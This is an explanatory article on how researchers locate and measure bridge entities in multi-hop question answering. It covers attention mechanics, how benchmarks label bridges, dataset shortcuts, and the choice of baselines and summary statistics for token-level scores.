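# Bridge entities in multi-hop questions: what token-level signals show about a language model's reasoning

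## Multi-hop questions, bridge entities and the signals inside a language model

"Where did the author of *Princeps Pastorum* die?" is a multi-hop question, one that takes at least two facts to answer. *Princeps Pastorum* is a papal letter about Catholic missions, which the Holy See lists as an encyclical of Pope John XXIII dated 28 November 1959. John XXIII died in the Apostolic Palace in Vatican City in 1963. The question doesn't name the pope, so someone with an encyclopedia would first find his name in the article on the letter, then look up his place of death in his biography.

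Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Route*, use this question to show that ordinary search, which compares passages with the question as a whole, finds the passage about the letter but rarely the biography. Each step from an entity to a related entity or fact is a hop. Here one hop leads from the letter to its author, John XXIII, and another leads from him to his place of death. John XXIII is the bridge entity because he connects the two hops. The term dates back at least to *HOTPOTQA*, a benchmark that Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. Their example is a question about the birth date of the singer and songwriter of Radiohead, where the bridge is Thom Yorke. Both questions describe the bridge without naming it. If the first question used "John XXIII" in place of "the author of *Princeps Pastorum*", the biography alone would be enough to answer it.

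When a language model is given such a question with a set of documents, the documents that contain a needed fact are called supporting documents and the rest are called distractors. HotpotQA's standard set-up mixes two supporting paragraphs with eight distractors. A good distractor for the question about *Princeps Pastorum* would be a passage on *Evangelii praecones*, a 1951 letter by Pope Pius XII. Both letters are about missions, and both were written by popes with a biography and a place of death. If some quantity inside the model is higher at the name John XXIII than at the name Pius XII, that might be a sign that the model has identified who wrote *Princeps Pastorum*. A growing body of research on the internals of language models examines whether such differences exist, where in the text they appear and what they mean.

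Some of that research gives the model no documents, so it has to recall both facts from memory. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, chose this closed-book setting because questions with paragraphs attached mix recall from training with reading from the prompt. When a model is given the passage on *Princeps Pastorum*, for example, the author's name may already have appeared many times in its training data, so a trace of John XXIII inside the model need not come from the passage.

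### How a transformer processes the prompt

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers that produce text from left to right. They work on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). A bridge entity such as "John XXIII" usually takes up several tokens, so any score for it depends on which tokens researchers count.

The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as having two main parts. A feedforward network transforms each position separately, and a set of attention heads moves information between positions. Because only the attention heads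 move information between positions, the name in a passage can affect the answer at the end of the prompt only through attention.

For the token at position *i*, a head computes a weight for every position *j* up to and including *i*:

$$a_{i,j}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $q_i$ (the query) and $k_j$ (the key) are vectors that the head computes from the hidden states at the two positions with learned matrices, and $d$ is their length. The formula applies the softmax function, which turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then takes a third vector, the value, from each position, averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state at *i*.

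Because the weights are shares of a total, each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores. If the scaled score is 3 for "John", 1 for "Pius" and 0 for two other tokens, "John" gets a weight of about 0.81. With a thousand other tokens at 0, the same score of 3 yields a weight of about 0.02. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a weight can also mislead because it leaves out the size of the value vector it multiplies, so a large weight on a small vector contributes very little to the output.

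The sum in the formula stops at *i*, a restriction called the causal mask. The decoder in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, enforces it by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a lower triangular table of weights, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

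The effect on reading comprehension can be large. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 left-to-right models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options. When the passage comes last, the model processes the options before it reaches the evidence, and later tokens can use the earlier hidden states but cannot change them. Models without a causal mask showed almost no gap, and repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points.

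After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at position *i* by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the token at *i* + 1. The answer position is the position from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. In Kim and colleagues' prompts, which end in "Answer:", it is the colon.

### Where a bridge can leave a trace

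If a prompt gives the passages, then the question, then "Answer:", a signal for John XXIII could appear where the passages name him, at the question words that describe him, or at the answer position.

The name occurs in both supporting documents. In the passage on the letter, it completes the hop from work to author, while in the biography it starts the hop to the place of death. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, give the two occurrences separate symbols for this reason. The hidden states at both occurrences can't reflect the question, because the model computes them before it reaches the question. They would be the same if the question were about the author's birthplace or about Pius XII. The question can, however, affect how strongly later tokens draw on the two mentions.

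The order of the documents matters in the same way. If the biography comes before the passage on the letter, the biography's hidden states cannot reflect what that passage says about who wrote the letter. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, tested the effect of order on MuSiQue, a benchmark of two- to four-hop questions. A Qwen2.5 7B model they had trained on the task scored 58.1% with the documents in their original order. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points when the supporting documents followed the order of the hops and fell by 2.4 points when that order was reversed. Without that training, order had no consistent effect on the left-to-right models, so the mask limits what each position can hold but does not alone determine how well a model answers.

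The words "the author of *Princeps Pastorum*" come after the passages, and here an attention head can bring in information about John XXIII. The exact token matters because at "author" the model has not yet read which work the question is about. The description is complete only at the last token of "Pastorum". Researchers studying questions answered from memory look at the equivalent position. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and looked for Stevie Wonder in the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'".

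By the answer position the model has read the whole prompt, but it has to produce a place there, and it may have finished using the bridge entity, Pope John XXIII, several layers earlier. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found a similar division when models answered questions from memory. They could often decode the bridge at the end of its description, mostly from early layers, and the final answer at the last token of the prompt, from later layers.

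A null result at one token is therefore weak evidence about another. A researcher who looks for John XXIII only at the colon might find nothing, even if the model identified him correctly at "Pastorum". For questions with several bridges, Liu and colleagues report that the later bridges rank much lower at the last word of the question than at the words that describe them. Conversely, a strong trace at the description does not show that anything reached the colon.

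Even within a passage, the signal may not appear on the entity's name. *HeadRank* (2026), which ranks passages by the attention they receive from selected and further trained heads, shows an example question that needs the biographies of two film-makers. In one article the attention peaks on the surname "Yates", and in the other, on Pietro Germi, it peaks on the full stop at the end of a sentence. This is only one example, but it is unsurprising because the causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The full stop can therefore carry information from the whole sentence, including what comes after the name. A score that counts only attention to the name's tokens would miss the peak on the full stop.

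### What researchers measure

Attention measures record how much weight one token gives to another, sometimes corrected for the size of the vectors that the attention head moves. Decoding translates a hidden state into words, most simply by applying the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer (a vocabulary projection, or logit lens) and checking how high a token such as "John" scores. Uncertainty measures describe the model's prediction at a given position, for instance how widely the probability spreads over possible next tokens. Attribution scores estimate how much each input token contributed to an output, using either gradients or the change in the output when researchers remove that token.

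These quantities relate to the text in different ways. An attention weight links a token that receives information to a token that supplies it. An attribution score links an input token to an output. A decoded hidden state belongs to one position, and uncertainty at a position concerns the next token. "The signal is higher at the bridge" is therefore ambiguous. It could refer to the attention weight from "Pastorum" to a mention of John XXIII, to a projection at "Pastorum" itself, or to the mention's contribution to the answer "Vatican City".

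### A high score, a representation and a use

Suppose a head at "Pastorum" gives the mentions of John XXIII ten times the weight it gives those of Pius XII. This shows that a score is high at the bridge, but not that the model represents the bridge, meaning that a hidden state carries the information that the author is John XXIII. Showing that the model uses the bridge, meaning that this information helps produce the answer, would take still more evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily researchers have slid from one kind of claim to another, in particular from finding that information can be recovered from a model to concluding that the model computes with it.

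A name may score highly for mundane reasons, such as occurring more often than its rivals or appearing in a favoured part of the prompt. The score may also depend on the method used to measure it. Hu and colleagues treat the choice of measurement as part of the evidence for any claim about mechanism, and cite visualisation methods that produce convincing pictures only weakly related to the computation they are meant to explain.

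*Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes several senses of "representation". In the least restrictive, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, whether or not the information has any effect. By that standard, the hidden state at a mention of John XXIII represents him almost trivially, because the name is in the input. The claim becomes interesting at positions where the text does not spell out the name, so decoding experiments concentrate on the description and the end of the prompt. Harding's stricter definition, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), also requires that the system use the information for its task. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it includes in the definition something that experiments have to find out, namely whether the system uses the information.

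A decodable bridge does not guarantee a right answer. Biran and colleagues compared two-hop questions that a model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own. In LLaMA 2 13B, they could decode the bridge at the end of its description in 49% of the correct cases and 48% of the incorrect ones. Other models showed larger gaps, and in Pythia 6.9B the bridge was decodable slightly more often in the incorrect cases. These failures do not prove that the model ignored the bridge. Biran and colleagues' explanation is that the model sometimes identifies it too late for the remaining layers to look up the second fact.

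A right answer also doesn't guarantee that the model used the bridge entity. Only popes issue papal encyclicals, and "Vatican City" is a fair guess for where a pope died, so a model could answer the *Princeps Pastorum* question without identifying which pope wrote it. Such shortcuts are probably not rare. When Huang and colleagues removed the first-hop document from their prompts, accuracy fell, but the models still answered a fairly large share of the questions correctly.

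Testing whether a model uses the bridge entity requires changing something inside the model and observing the output. Yang and colleagues did this in their "Superstition" experiments, which tested recall of the bridge and its use separately. Replacing a description of someone else with one of Stevie Wonder strengthened the internal trace of his name in about 70% of cases. Artificially strengthening that trace moved the model's output closer to its output when the prompt names him in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. The evidence for recall is therefore noticeably better than the evidence for use.

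Altering a component can change a model's answer without showing what that component does. Kim and colleagues looked for attention heads that carry an already identified bridge into the answer. Ablating one group of them, by replacing each head's output with an average, hurt the prediction of the right answer 39 to 89 times as much as ablating random heads. The model clearly depends on these heads for two-hop questions, but the ablation doesn't show that they carry the bridge. For this group, that claim rests on how the researchers selected the heads. They favoured heads that matter when the model has to infer the bridge over heads that matter when the prompt supplies it. They tested whether the bridge's name could be decoded only for other heads, specific to single languages, and that test used the hidden state of the whole layer rather than the head's output.

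## How multi-hop benchmarks identify the bridge entity

To compare a score at the bridge entity with a score elsewhere, researchers need to know which tokens name the bridge. They could mark John XXIII by hand in the *Princeps Pastorum* question, but experiments use hundreds or thousands of questions, so the labels usually come from a benchmark. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are the three standard benchmarks when the prompt includes documents, and all three use paragraphs from Wikipedia. The benchmarks differ in how their questions were written, which affects how reliably a program can find the bridge.

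| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
| Questions | 112,779 | 192,606 | 24,814 |
| Hops | 2 | 2 or 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Documents per prompt | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Supporting documents | 2 | 2 or 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Annotations | supporting sentences, question type | supporting sentences, question type, evidence triples | supporting paragraphs, sub-questions and their answers |
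| Where the bridge is | no label | the entity that two triples share | the answers to the earlier sub-questions |

### HotpotQA

To build HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues collected the hyperlinks in the first paragraph of every English Wikipedia article and treated the article each link pointed to as a likely bridge. Some articles, such as those on countries, make poor bridges because articles with little in common link to them, so the team used only hand-picked categories of pages. Crowd workers then saw the two linked paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that determine the answer. For comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams, the two paragraphs came from a list of similar entities instead. The eight distractor paragraphs came from a word-matching search on the question.

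Each question has a type, "bridge" or "comparison". The development set, which researchers often use for evaluation because the test answers are not public, has 5,918 bridge questions and 1,487 comparison questions, according to Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning*. The "bridge" type also includes questions that have no intermediate entity. Yang and colleagues classified 100 development and test questions by hand, and in 42 of them the reader has to identify an intermediate entity before taking the second hop, as with *Princeps Pastorum*. In another 15, the reader looks for a single entity that fits two descriptions, as in "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" The two paragraphs have Dave Parker in common, but he is the answer, not an intermediate entity. Such cases make up nearly a quarter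 of the sampled questions that were not comparisons or faulty, and filtering by type does not remove them because they are also labeled "bridge".

### Recovering the bridge in HotpotQA

The released data do not label the bridge entity, so Jiang and Bansal took it to be the title of one supporting document that also appears in the text of the other. The passage on *Princeps Pastorum* names John XXIII, whose biography is the other supporting document, so this rule selects him as the bridge. But if the biography also mentions *Princeps Pastorum*, both titles qualify.

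Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the ... Sub-Questions?*, handle this by separating three cases. If only one paragraph's title appears in the other paragraph, that title is the bridge. If neither does, perhaps because the text uses another name for the entity, they choose the title that overlaps more with the other paragraph. If both do, they choose the title missing from the question and the answer, which would again be John XXIII. If these tests leave no candidate or two candidates, the bridge stays unidentified.

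Even the longer rule fails on the example Yang and colleagues use to introduce HotpotQA. The question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun, and the supporting paragraphs are about Mother Love Bone and the album *Return to Olympus*. The singer Andrew Wood connects the facts, but neither paragraph has his name as its title. The rule returns "Mother Love Bone" because that title appears in the paragraph on the album. The check against the question would have caught this, but Tang and colleagues apply it only when both titles match. A researcher who trusted the label would be measuring attention to a name already in the question, which could be high simply because the words match.

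For the Pittsburgh Pirates question, the rule returns Dave Parker, who is the answer, so a signal "at the bridge" would be a signal at the answer. In a third example, the label is right but only partly useful. The question asks which city Marine Air Control Group 28 is located in, and the bridge is the air station at Cherry Point. The question never describes the air station, so it has no token like "Pastorum" where we could look for the bridge.

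Searching for the title in the text causes smaller errors. Wikipedia titles can include a clarifying word that running text omits, such as "film" in "End of Days (film)". The basketball player Buddy Hield's biography begins with "Chavano Rainier 'Buddy' Hield", so an exact search for "Buddy Hield" finds the mention in the first-hop document but misses this one in the last-hop document.

In *Simple yet Effective Bridge Reasoning for Open-Domain Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2019) instead took the bridge entity to be the title of the supporting passage that contains the answer, choosing at random if several did. In the Mother Love Bone example, the bridge would be the album *Return to Olympus*. Two studies that report results at HotpotQA's bridge entities may therefore be measuring at different entities.

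The title rule is still informative on average. Jiang and Bansal trained a network to find the bridge entity that the rule identifies as its first step, and without that training its exact-match score (the share of answers identical to the reference) fell by about 3.6 points. For token-level work, a smaller set with human-checked labels is probably more useful than the full benchmark. Tang and colleagues produced such a set of 1,000 questions, in which annotators reviewed and corrected the sub-questions and their answers.

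### Evidence triples in 2WikiMultiHopQA

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds questions from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, property and object. One triple gives Summit Entertainment as the distributor of *La La Land*, and another gives Bernd Eichinger as a founder of Summit Entertainment. A template combines them into a question about who founded the company that distributed the film. The dataset includes both triples with the question, so no one has to guess that the bridge is Summit Entertainment, the object of the first triple and the subject of the second. Ho and colleagues also required the paragraph on the film to mention the bridge but not the answer.

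The benchmark has 86,979 of these "compositional" questions, 57,989 comparisons and 40,160 "bridge-comparison" questions, which compare facts about two bridges, such as the birth dates of two films' directors. The remaining 7,478 are "inference" questions, in which a single word replaces both relations. One asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The bridge is his father, the 6th Earl, and the answer is the 5th Earl. *ConRAG* (2026) notes that the wording of such a question does not hint at the bridge. This example is also awkward to measure because all three men are called John Cecil, Earl of Exeter, and only the number distinguishes them.

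A triple records what Wikidata contains, which may differ from what is in the paragraph. Ho and colleagues accepted a sentence as evidence if the object's name appeared in it. For the triple recording that Hrant Dink was the spouse of Rakel Dink, they therefore accepted a sentence that describes her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation but doesn't mention a marriage. They found such a mismatch in 8 of 100 sampled questions. If a model answers one of these questions correctly, the missing fact must have come from its memory or from a guess.

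### Intermediate answers in MuSiQue

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) built multi-hop questions from single-hop questions in five existing datasets. It joined two questions whenever the answer to one was a named entity that the other mentioned. Three automatic checks tested whether both mentions referred to the same entity, and crowd workers confirmed this before writing the combined question. The dataset keeps the original questions and answers with each combined question, and every answer except the last is a bridge entity.

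One of the resulting questions is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" It has three hops:

1. At what location did Billy Giles die? Belfast.
2. What part of the UK is Belfast located in? Northern Ireland.
3. What is the unit of currency in Northern Ireland? Pound sterling.

In the released data, placeholders stand for the earlier answers, as *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes, so the second question would ask about "#1" and the third about "#2". To turn "Belfast" into a labelled token span, a program can search for the word in the paragraphs for the first and second sub-questions, note where each match starts and ends, and look up which tokens cover those characters. The sub-questions also give each match a role:

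| Entity | Ends a hop in the paragraph for | Starts a hop in the paragraph for | Words in the question that describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfast | sub-question 1 | sub-question 2 | "where Billy Giles died" |
| Northern Ireland | sub-question 2 | sub-question 3 | none |
| pound sterling | sub-question 3 | (answer) | "What currency" |

The annotations do not include the last column, so researchers have to fill it in themselves. The description of Belfast ends at "died", but Northern Ireland has no description. Trivedi and colleagues encouraged workers to write short questions and leave inferences implicit, so gaps like this are likely among the longer chains.

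The search also returns irrelevant matches. If the paragraph on Giles mentions Northern Ireland, the program will find the second bridge in the first hop's document, and the researcher has to decide whether to count it. Sentence labels would help, but MuSiQue has none (*Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, 2023).

### Questions that can be answered without the bridge

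A model may not need the bridge entity to answer a question, even when the bridge is labelled correctly. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early transformer, to read each HotpotQA paragraph separately and return the answer from the most promising one (*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*). The model could not combine paragraphs, but it scored 67.1 on F1, a 0–100 measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The best multi-hop system they listed for the same setting scored 69.8.

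People also did nearly as well with one supporting paragraph missing. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld the supporting paragraph that did not contain the answer. This is better evidence that the questions are at fault, because it doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. Min and colleagues also checked 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed more than one hop. Another 35 could be answered in one hop because the distractors were too weak. One example question was about the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs was about an animal. Of the rest, 26 contained a part that was enough to find the answer, 8 were single-hop questions, and 4 had faulty answers.

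Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence without access to the others. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that this may overstate what such a model can do, since one sentence can contain several plausible answers. One example question asks where a hotel company connected to the Oberoi family has its head office. The sentence with the answer, Delhi, begins "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in", which repeats much of the question. The bridge entity is the Oberoi Group, so word matching alone could raise a model's attention to the bridge even if the model never inferred the connection.

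Tang and colleagues tested whether systems that answered the full question correctly could also answer its parts. Three leading systems got at least one sub-question wrong in 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they answered correctly. Some of those errors were only differences in wording, and more lenient matching lowers the range to about 38% to 49%. The first sub-question matters most here because its answer is the bridge. Under the lenient scoring, the systems failed to name the bridge in roughly 27% to 32% of the questions they answered correctly. This fits with the other evidence of shortcuts, but it does not prove that the systems ignored the bridge, since a system trained on long questions may fail on short ones.

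MuSiQue was a response to these findings. Suppose a model answers each hop correctly with probability *p*. It can then complete *k* hops with probability at most $p^k$, which for *p* = 0.8 and four hops is about 0.41. A model that skips to the last sub-question and guesses succeeds with some probability *r* that does not shrink as the chain grows. Trivedi and colleagues wanted *r* to be lower than $p^k$, so that following the chain pays off. For a first question $q_1$ with answer $a_1$ and a second question $q_2$ with answer $a_2$, they looked for pairs satisfying

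$$M(q_1,\varnothing)\neq a_1 \quad\text{and}\quad M(q_2^{\text{masked}},C)\neq a_2.$$

Here *M* is a trained question-answering model, $\varnothing$ means it gets no documents, *C* is a set of paragraphs, and "masked" means the bridge's name is missing from the second question. In the Giles example, a model should not be able to infer the currency from "What is the unit of currency in ___?" and the paragraphs alone. In practice the filter used score thresholds instead of strict inequality, and only 26.5% of second questions passed.

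Trivedi and colleagues also chose distractors from the paragraphs that answer other questions in the pool, and kept questions, answers and paragraphs from overlapping between the training and test sets. A model restricted to one paragraph scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. On a version of MuSiQue built without the masking filter, it scored 59.2. Some shortcuts remain in the finished dataset. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filter on the validation set, only 79.0% of second questions passed.

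A single-hop model solved 154,878 of the 192,606 questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, and Ho and colleagues put all the solved questions in the training set. A study of bridge signals will therefore include many more questions with shortcuts if it samples from the training set than if it uses the development set.

The systems in these studies are now outdated. In *Track, Rank, Crack*, Liu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 search each question's own paragraphs step by step and keep structured notes. It reached an exact-match score of 66.1% on HotpotQA and 76.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On MuSiQue, it scored 66.5%, 63.7% and 53.1% on questions with two, three and four hops. The best system in the 2021 paper scored 49.8 on F1, which gives credit for partial matches. Newer models probably do better.

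Research on internal signals needs models with open weights, which tend to be weaker. Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, gave Llama 3.3 70B about 10,000 tokens of retrieved text per question and measured accuracies of 78.0% on HotpotQA, 48.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 35.2% on MuSiQue. Across their datasets, 73% to 84% of errors occurred even though the retrieved text contained the answer. Such errors are useful for comparing a model's internals on right and wrong answers. Higher scores do not remove the shortcuts, because even a capable model can still answer the question about the Congolese reserve by finding the only animal.

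### Reading, memory and closed-book questions

Large models can also answer some questions without using the documents, because their training data almost certainly include Wikipedia. Trivedi and colleagues trained BART to answer from the question alone, and it scored 19.6 F1 on HotpotQA, 27.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.6 on MuSiQue. BART is tiny by current standards, so a recent model could probably score far higher from memory. MuSiQue's filter against questions answerable without documents removed only those that models could answer around 2021, and a current model may know many of the facts that passed.

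If a model has never learned who wrote *Princeps Pastorum*, its failure on the closed-book two-hop question doesn't show whether it can combine facts, so dataset builders try to include only facts that models know. Yang and colleagues used well-known entities from Wikidata for TwoHopFact, the source of the "Superstition" prompts. The set has 45,595 pairs of one-hop and two-hop prompts, covering 52 combinations of relations.

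Other papers tested whether models could recall the underlying facts. *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark for methods that edit facts stored in a model, leaves out every chain with a fact that the model GPT-J could not recall. ChatGPT then wrote two- to four-hop questions from the remaining chains. Because the filter used only GPT-J, it guarantees little about which facts another model can recall. Biran and colleagues instead filtered their 82,020 queries separately for each model. For example, before counting a correct answer about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", they checked that the model could complete "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon. They used two more prompts per query to detect shortcuts.

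In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) introduce SOCRATES, which has the strictest filter against shortcuts. They built it because 85% of the queries in an earlier set were open to shortcuts. Their example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but a model could give that answer because it has often seen her name near the country's, or because "the country of" often precedes "United States". To prevent the first shortcut, they searched 4.8 billion documents and dropped every case in which the starting entity and the answer appeared in the same document. To limit the second, they excluded queries whose answers a model may be able to guess without the starting entity. They then count successes only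 among cases where the model knows both single facts.

This strictness leaves 7,232 cases, of which 6,975 have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. A result averaged over SOCRATES is therefore mostly about numbers such as 1984 and may not carry over to names such as John XXIII.

A benchmark can also use made-up facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models on such facts and held back the two-hop questions for testing. This rules out earlier exposure, though fine-tuning may store facts differently than ordinary training does.

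### Contrasts that the benchmarks allow

Researchers can use these annotations to compare prompts in which the bridge plays different roles. The crudest method is to compare HotpotQA's bridge questions with its comparison questions, which usually name both entities and have no bridge. However, the comparison questions also differ in wording and often have "yes" or "no" as the answer. 2WikiMultiHopQA allows a closer match between a question about which of two films came out first and one about which film has the older director. Both require a comparison, but only the second requires the model to find bridges, which are the directors.

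Replacing a description with a name is more precise. For the Giles question, a researcher can keep the same 20 paragraphs and ask, "What is the unit of currency in Northern Ireland?" The answer stays the same, but the model no longer has to identify either bridge. TwoHopFact's paired prompts allow the same comparison without documents. However, the named version puts the bridge's own tokens in the question, which alone may increase attention to matching words.

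Researchers can also remove evidence. MuSiQue pairs each question with an unanswerable version, in which no paragraph contains the answer to one of the sub-questions. If that sub-question is the first, "Belfast" appears nowhere in the prompt, and any trace of it at "died" would have to come from the model's memory. Huang and colleagues removed only the first-hop document, which leaves the bridge's name in place wherever another document mentions it. The unanswerable version is a better test of where a trace comes from, but it may also lack the second-hop paragraph, so lower accuracy on it than on the answerable one cannot be attributed to the first hop alone.

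## What counts as an elevated score

A score for the tokens that name the bridge entity is elevated only relative to a baseline. Attention weights, for example, are shares of a total, so a weight of 0.002 is low in a prompt of 100 tokens and high in one of 10,000. Studies of bridge entities use very different baselines.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a prompt contains passages on both papal letters and both popes, followed by the question about where the author of *Princeps Pastorum* died. We take one attention head at "Pastorum", the 1,000th token, average its weights on the tokens of "John XXIII", and get 0.0020. The numbers in this example are invented.

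| Baseline | Mean weight per token (invented) | Bridge divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.0010 | 2.0 |
| All entity names | 0.0016 | 1.25 |
| Pius XII, a distractor of the same type | 0.0020 | 1.0 |
| John XXIII, when the question is about *Evangelii praecones* | 0.0012 | 1.7 |

The bridge gets twice the weight of the average token, but many tokens are commas or words such as "the", so this comparison rules out little more than a head that spreads its attention evenly. The second baseline rules out a head that attends equally to every name, but not one that attends to people more than places because the question mentions an author. Pius XII, the other pope, scores exactly as high as John XXIII, which suggests that the head picks out popes rather than the author of *Princeps Pastorum*.

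The last baseline keeps the documents and the name but changes the question. It rules out explanations based on the name itself, such as its length, its frequency in the training data or its place in the prompt. Unlike the comparison between the two popes, this baseline suggests an elevated score, because John XXIII scores two-thirds higher when he is the bridge. Both results can be true if Pius XII's score is high for an unrelated reason, such as his name being in the last document and the model giving more attention to whatever comes last. The changed question makes Pius XII the bridge, so we can check his score too. If it rises from 0.0020 to 0.0028, each pope scores 0.0008 higher when he is the bridge, an effect hidden in the comparison between them. However, the two questions share words with different passages, so word matching could still explain the change.

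Published baselines vary a lot. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for useful attention heads in an embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector for search. A head's Bridge Focus Score is its total attention to the words that lead to the next document, averaged over the question's tokens. The score is enough to rank heads against one another, because all heads process the same texts, but it can't show that the bridge gets more attention than other names, since a head that attends strongly to every name would also score high.

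*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a stricter comparison. The models follow a chain of facts through a graph, and the measure is the share of positive attribution on the facts in the correct chain. This share was well above both chance and a baseline built from random edges of the graph. But the result covers only questions the models answered correctly, so it doesn't show whether the share is lower when they fail.

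Kim and colleagues used a same-entity baseline to select heads. For each head, they added its importance on questions that ask for the bridge to its importance on two-hop questions, then subtracted its importance on questions that name the bridge. Ranking the heads by two-hop importance alone gives almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, although Kim and colleagues report that the other two terms narrow the final selection.

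### Combining the tokens of a name

The example used a mean over all tokens of each name. Researchers could also have used the sum or the maximum. Suppose "John XXIII" has three tokens and occurs twice, while "Pius XII" has two tokens and occurs once:

| Name | Token weights (invented) | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John XXIII | 0.0025, 0.0020, 0.0015 at each of two mentions | 0.0120 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
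| Pius XII | 0.0030, 0.0010 at one mention | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 |

The bridge's score is three times the distractor's with the sum, equal to it with the mean, and lower with the maximum.

The sum of a head's attention over an entity's tokens measures the total attention the entity receives. It also grows with every extra token, which favors bridges for reasons unrelated to reasoning, because a bridge's name usually appears in both supporting documents while a distractor's may appear only once. The mean corrects for this but dilutes peaks, so a head that concentrates on the last token of each name will give long names lower scores. The maximum keeps the peak, but a name with more tokens has more chances of a high value. It is probably safest to compare the bridge with distractors that have similar numbers of tokens and mentions.

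The studies use all of these methods, sometimes in combination. Song and colleagues use a sum to choose heads but a mean to rank sentences. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) averages attention over the tokens of each document. *Sentinel* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to decide which sentences to keep when shortening a prompt. It adds up the weights within each sentence, which favors longer sentences.

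Liu and colleagues combine all mentions of an entity and take the highest value over the question's words. This gives an entity many chances to score well, so a high maximum alone would not mean much. To correct for this, they score the other candidates in the same way, then subtract the candidates' mean and divide by their standard deviation. This also puts the heads' scores on a common scale before they are averaged.

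### Summary measures

The simplest way to summarise results over many questions is the ratio of the bridge's score to a baseline, such as the ratio of 2.0 above. Ratios are easy to read, but they are unstable when the baseline is close to zero, because a tiny difference in scores can then produce a ratio of 20.

Other measures use only the order of the candidates. The top-*k* rate is the share of questions for which the bridge is among the *k* highest-scoring candidates. With *n* candidates, guessing gives *k*/*n*, so a top-five rate of 50% is impressive among 100 names and no better than chance among ten. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also gives credit for near misses. If the bridge has rank $r_i$ on question *i*, then over *N* questions

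$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 give a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Randomly ordering 20 candidates gives about 0.18 on average, so an MRR score also needs a chance level for comparison. Liu and colleagues report that their selected heads reached an MRR of 0.734 on 400 test questions, compared with 0.169 for chance.

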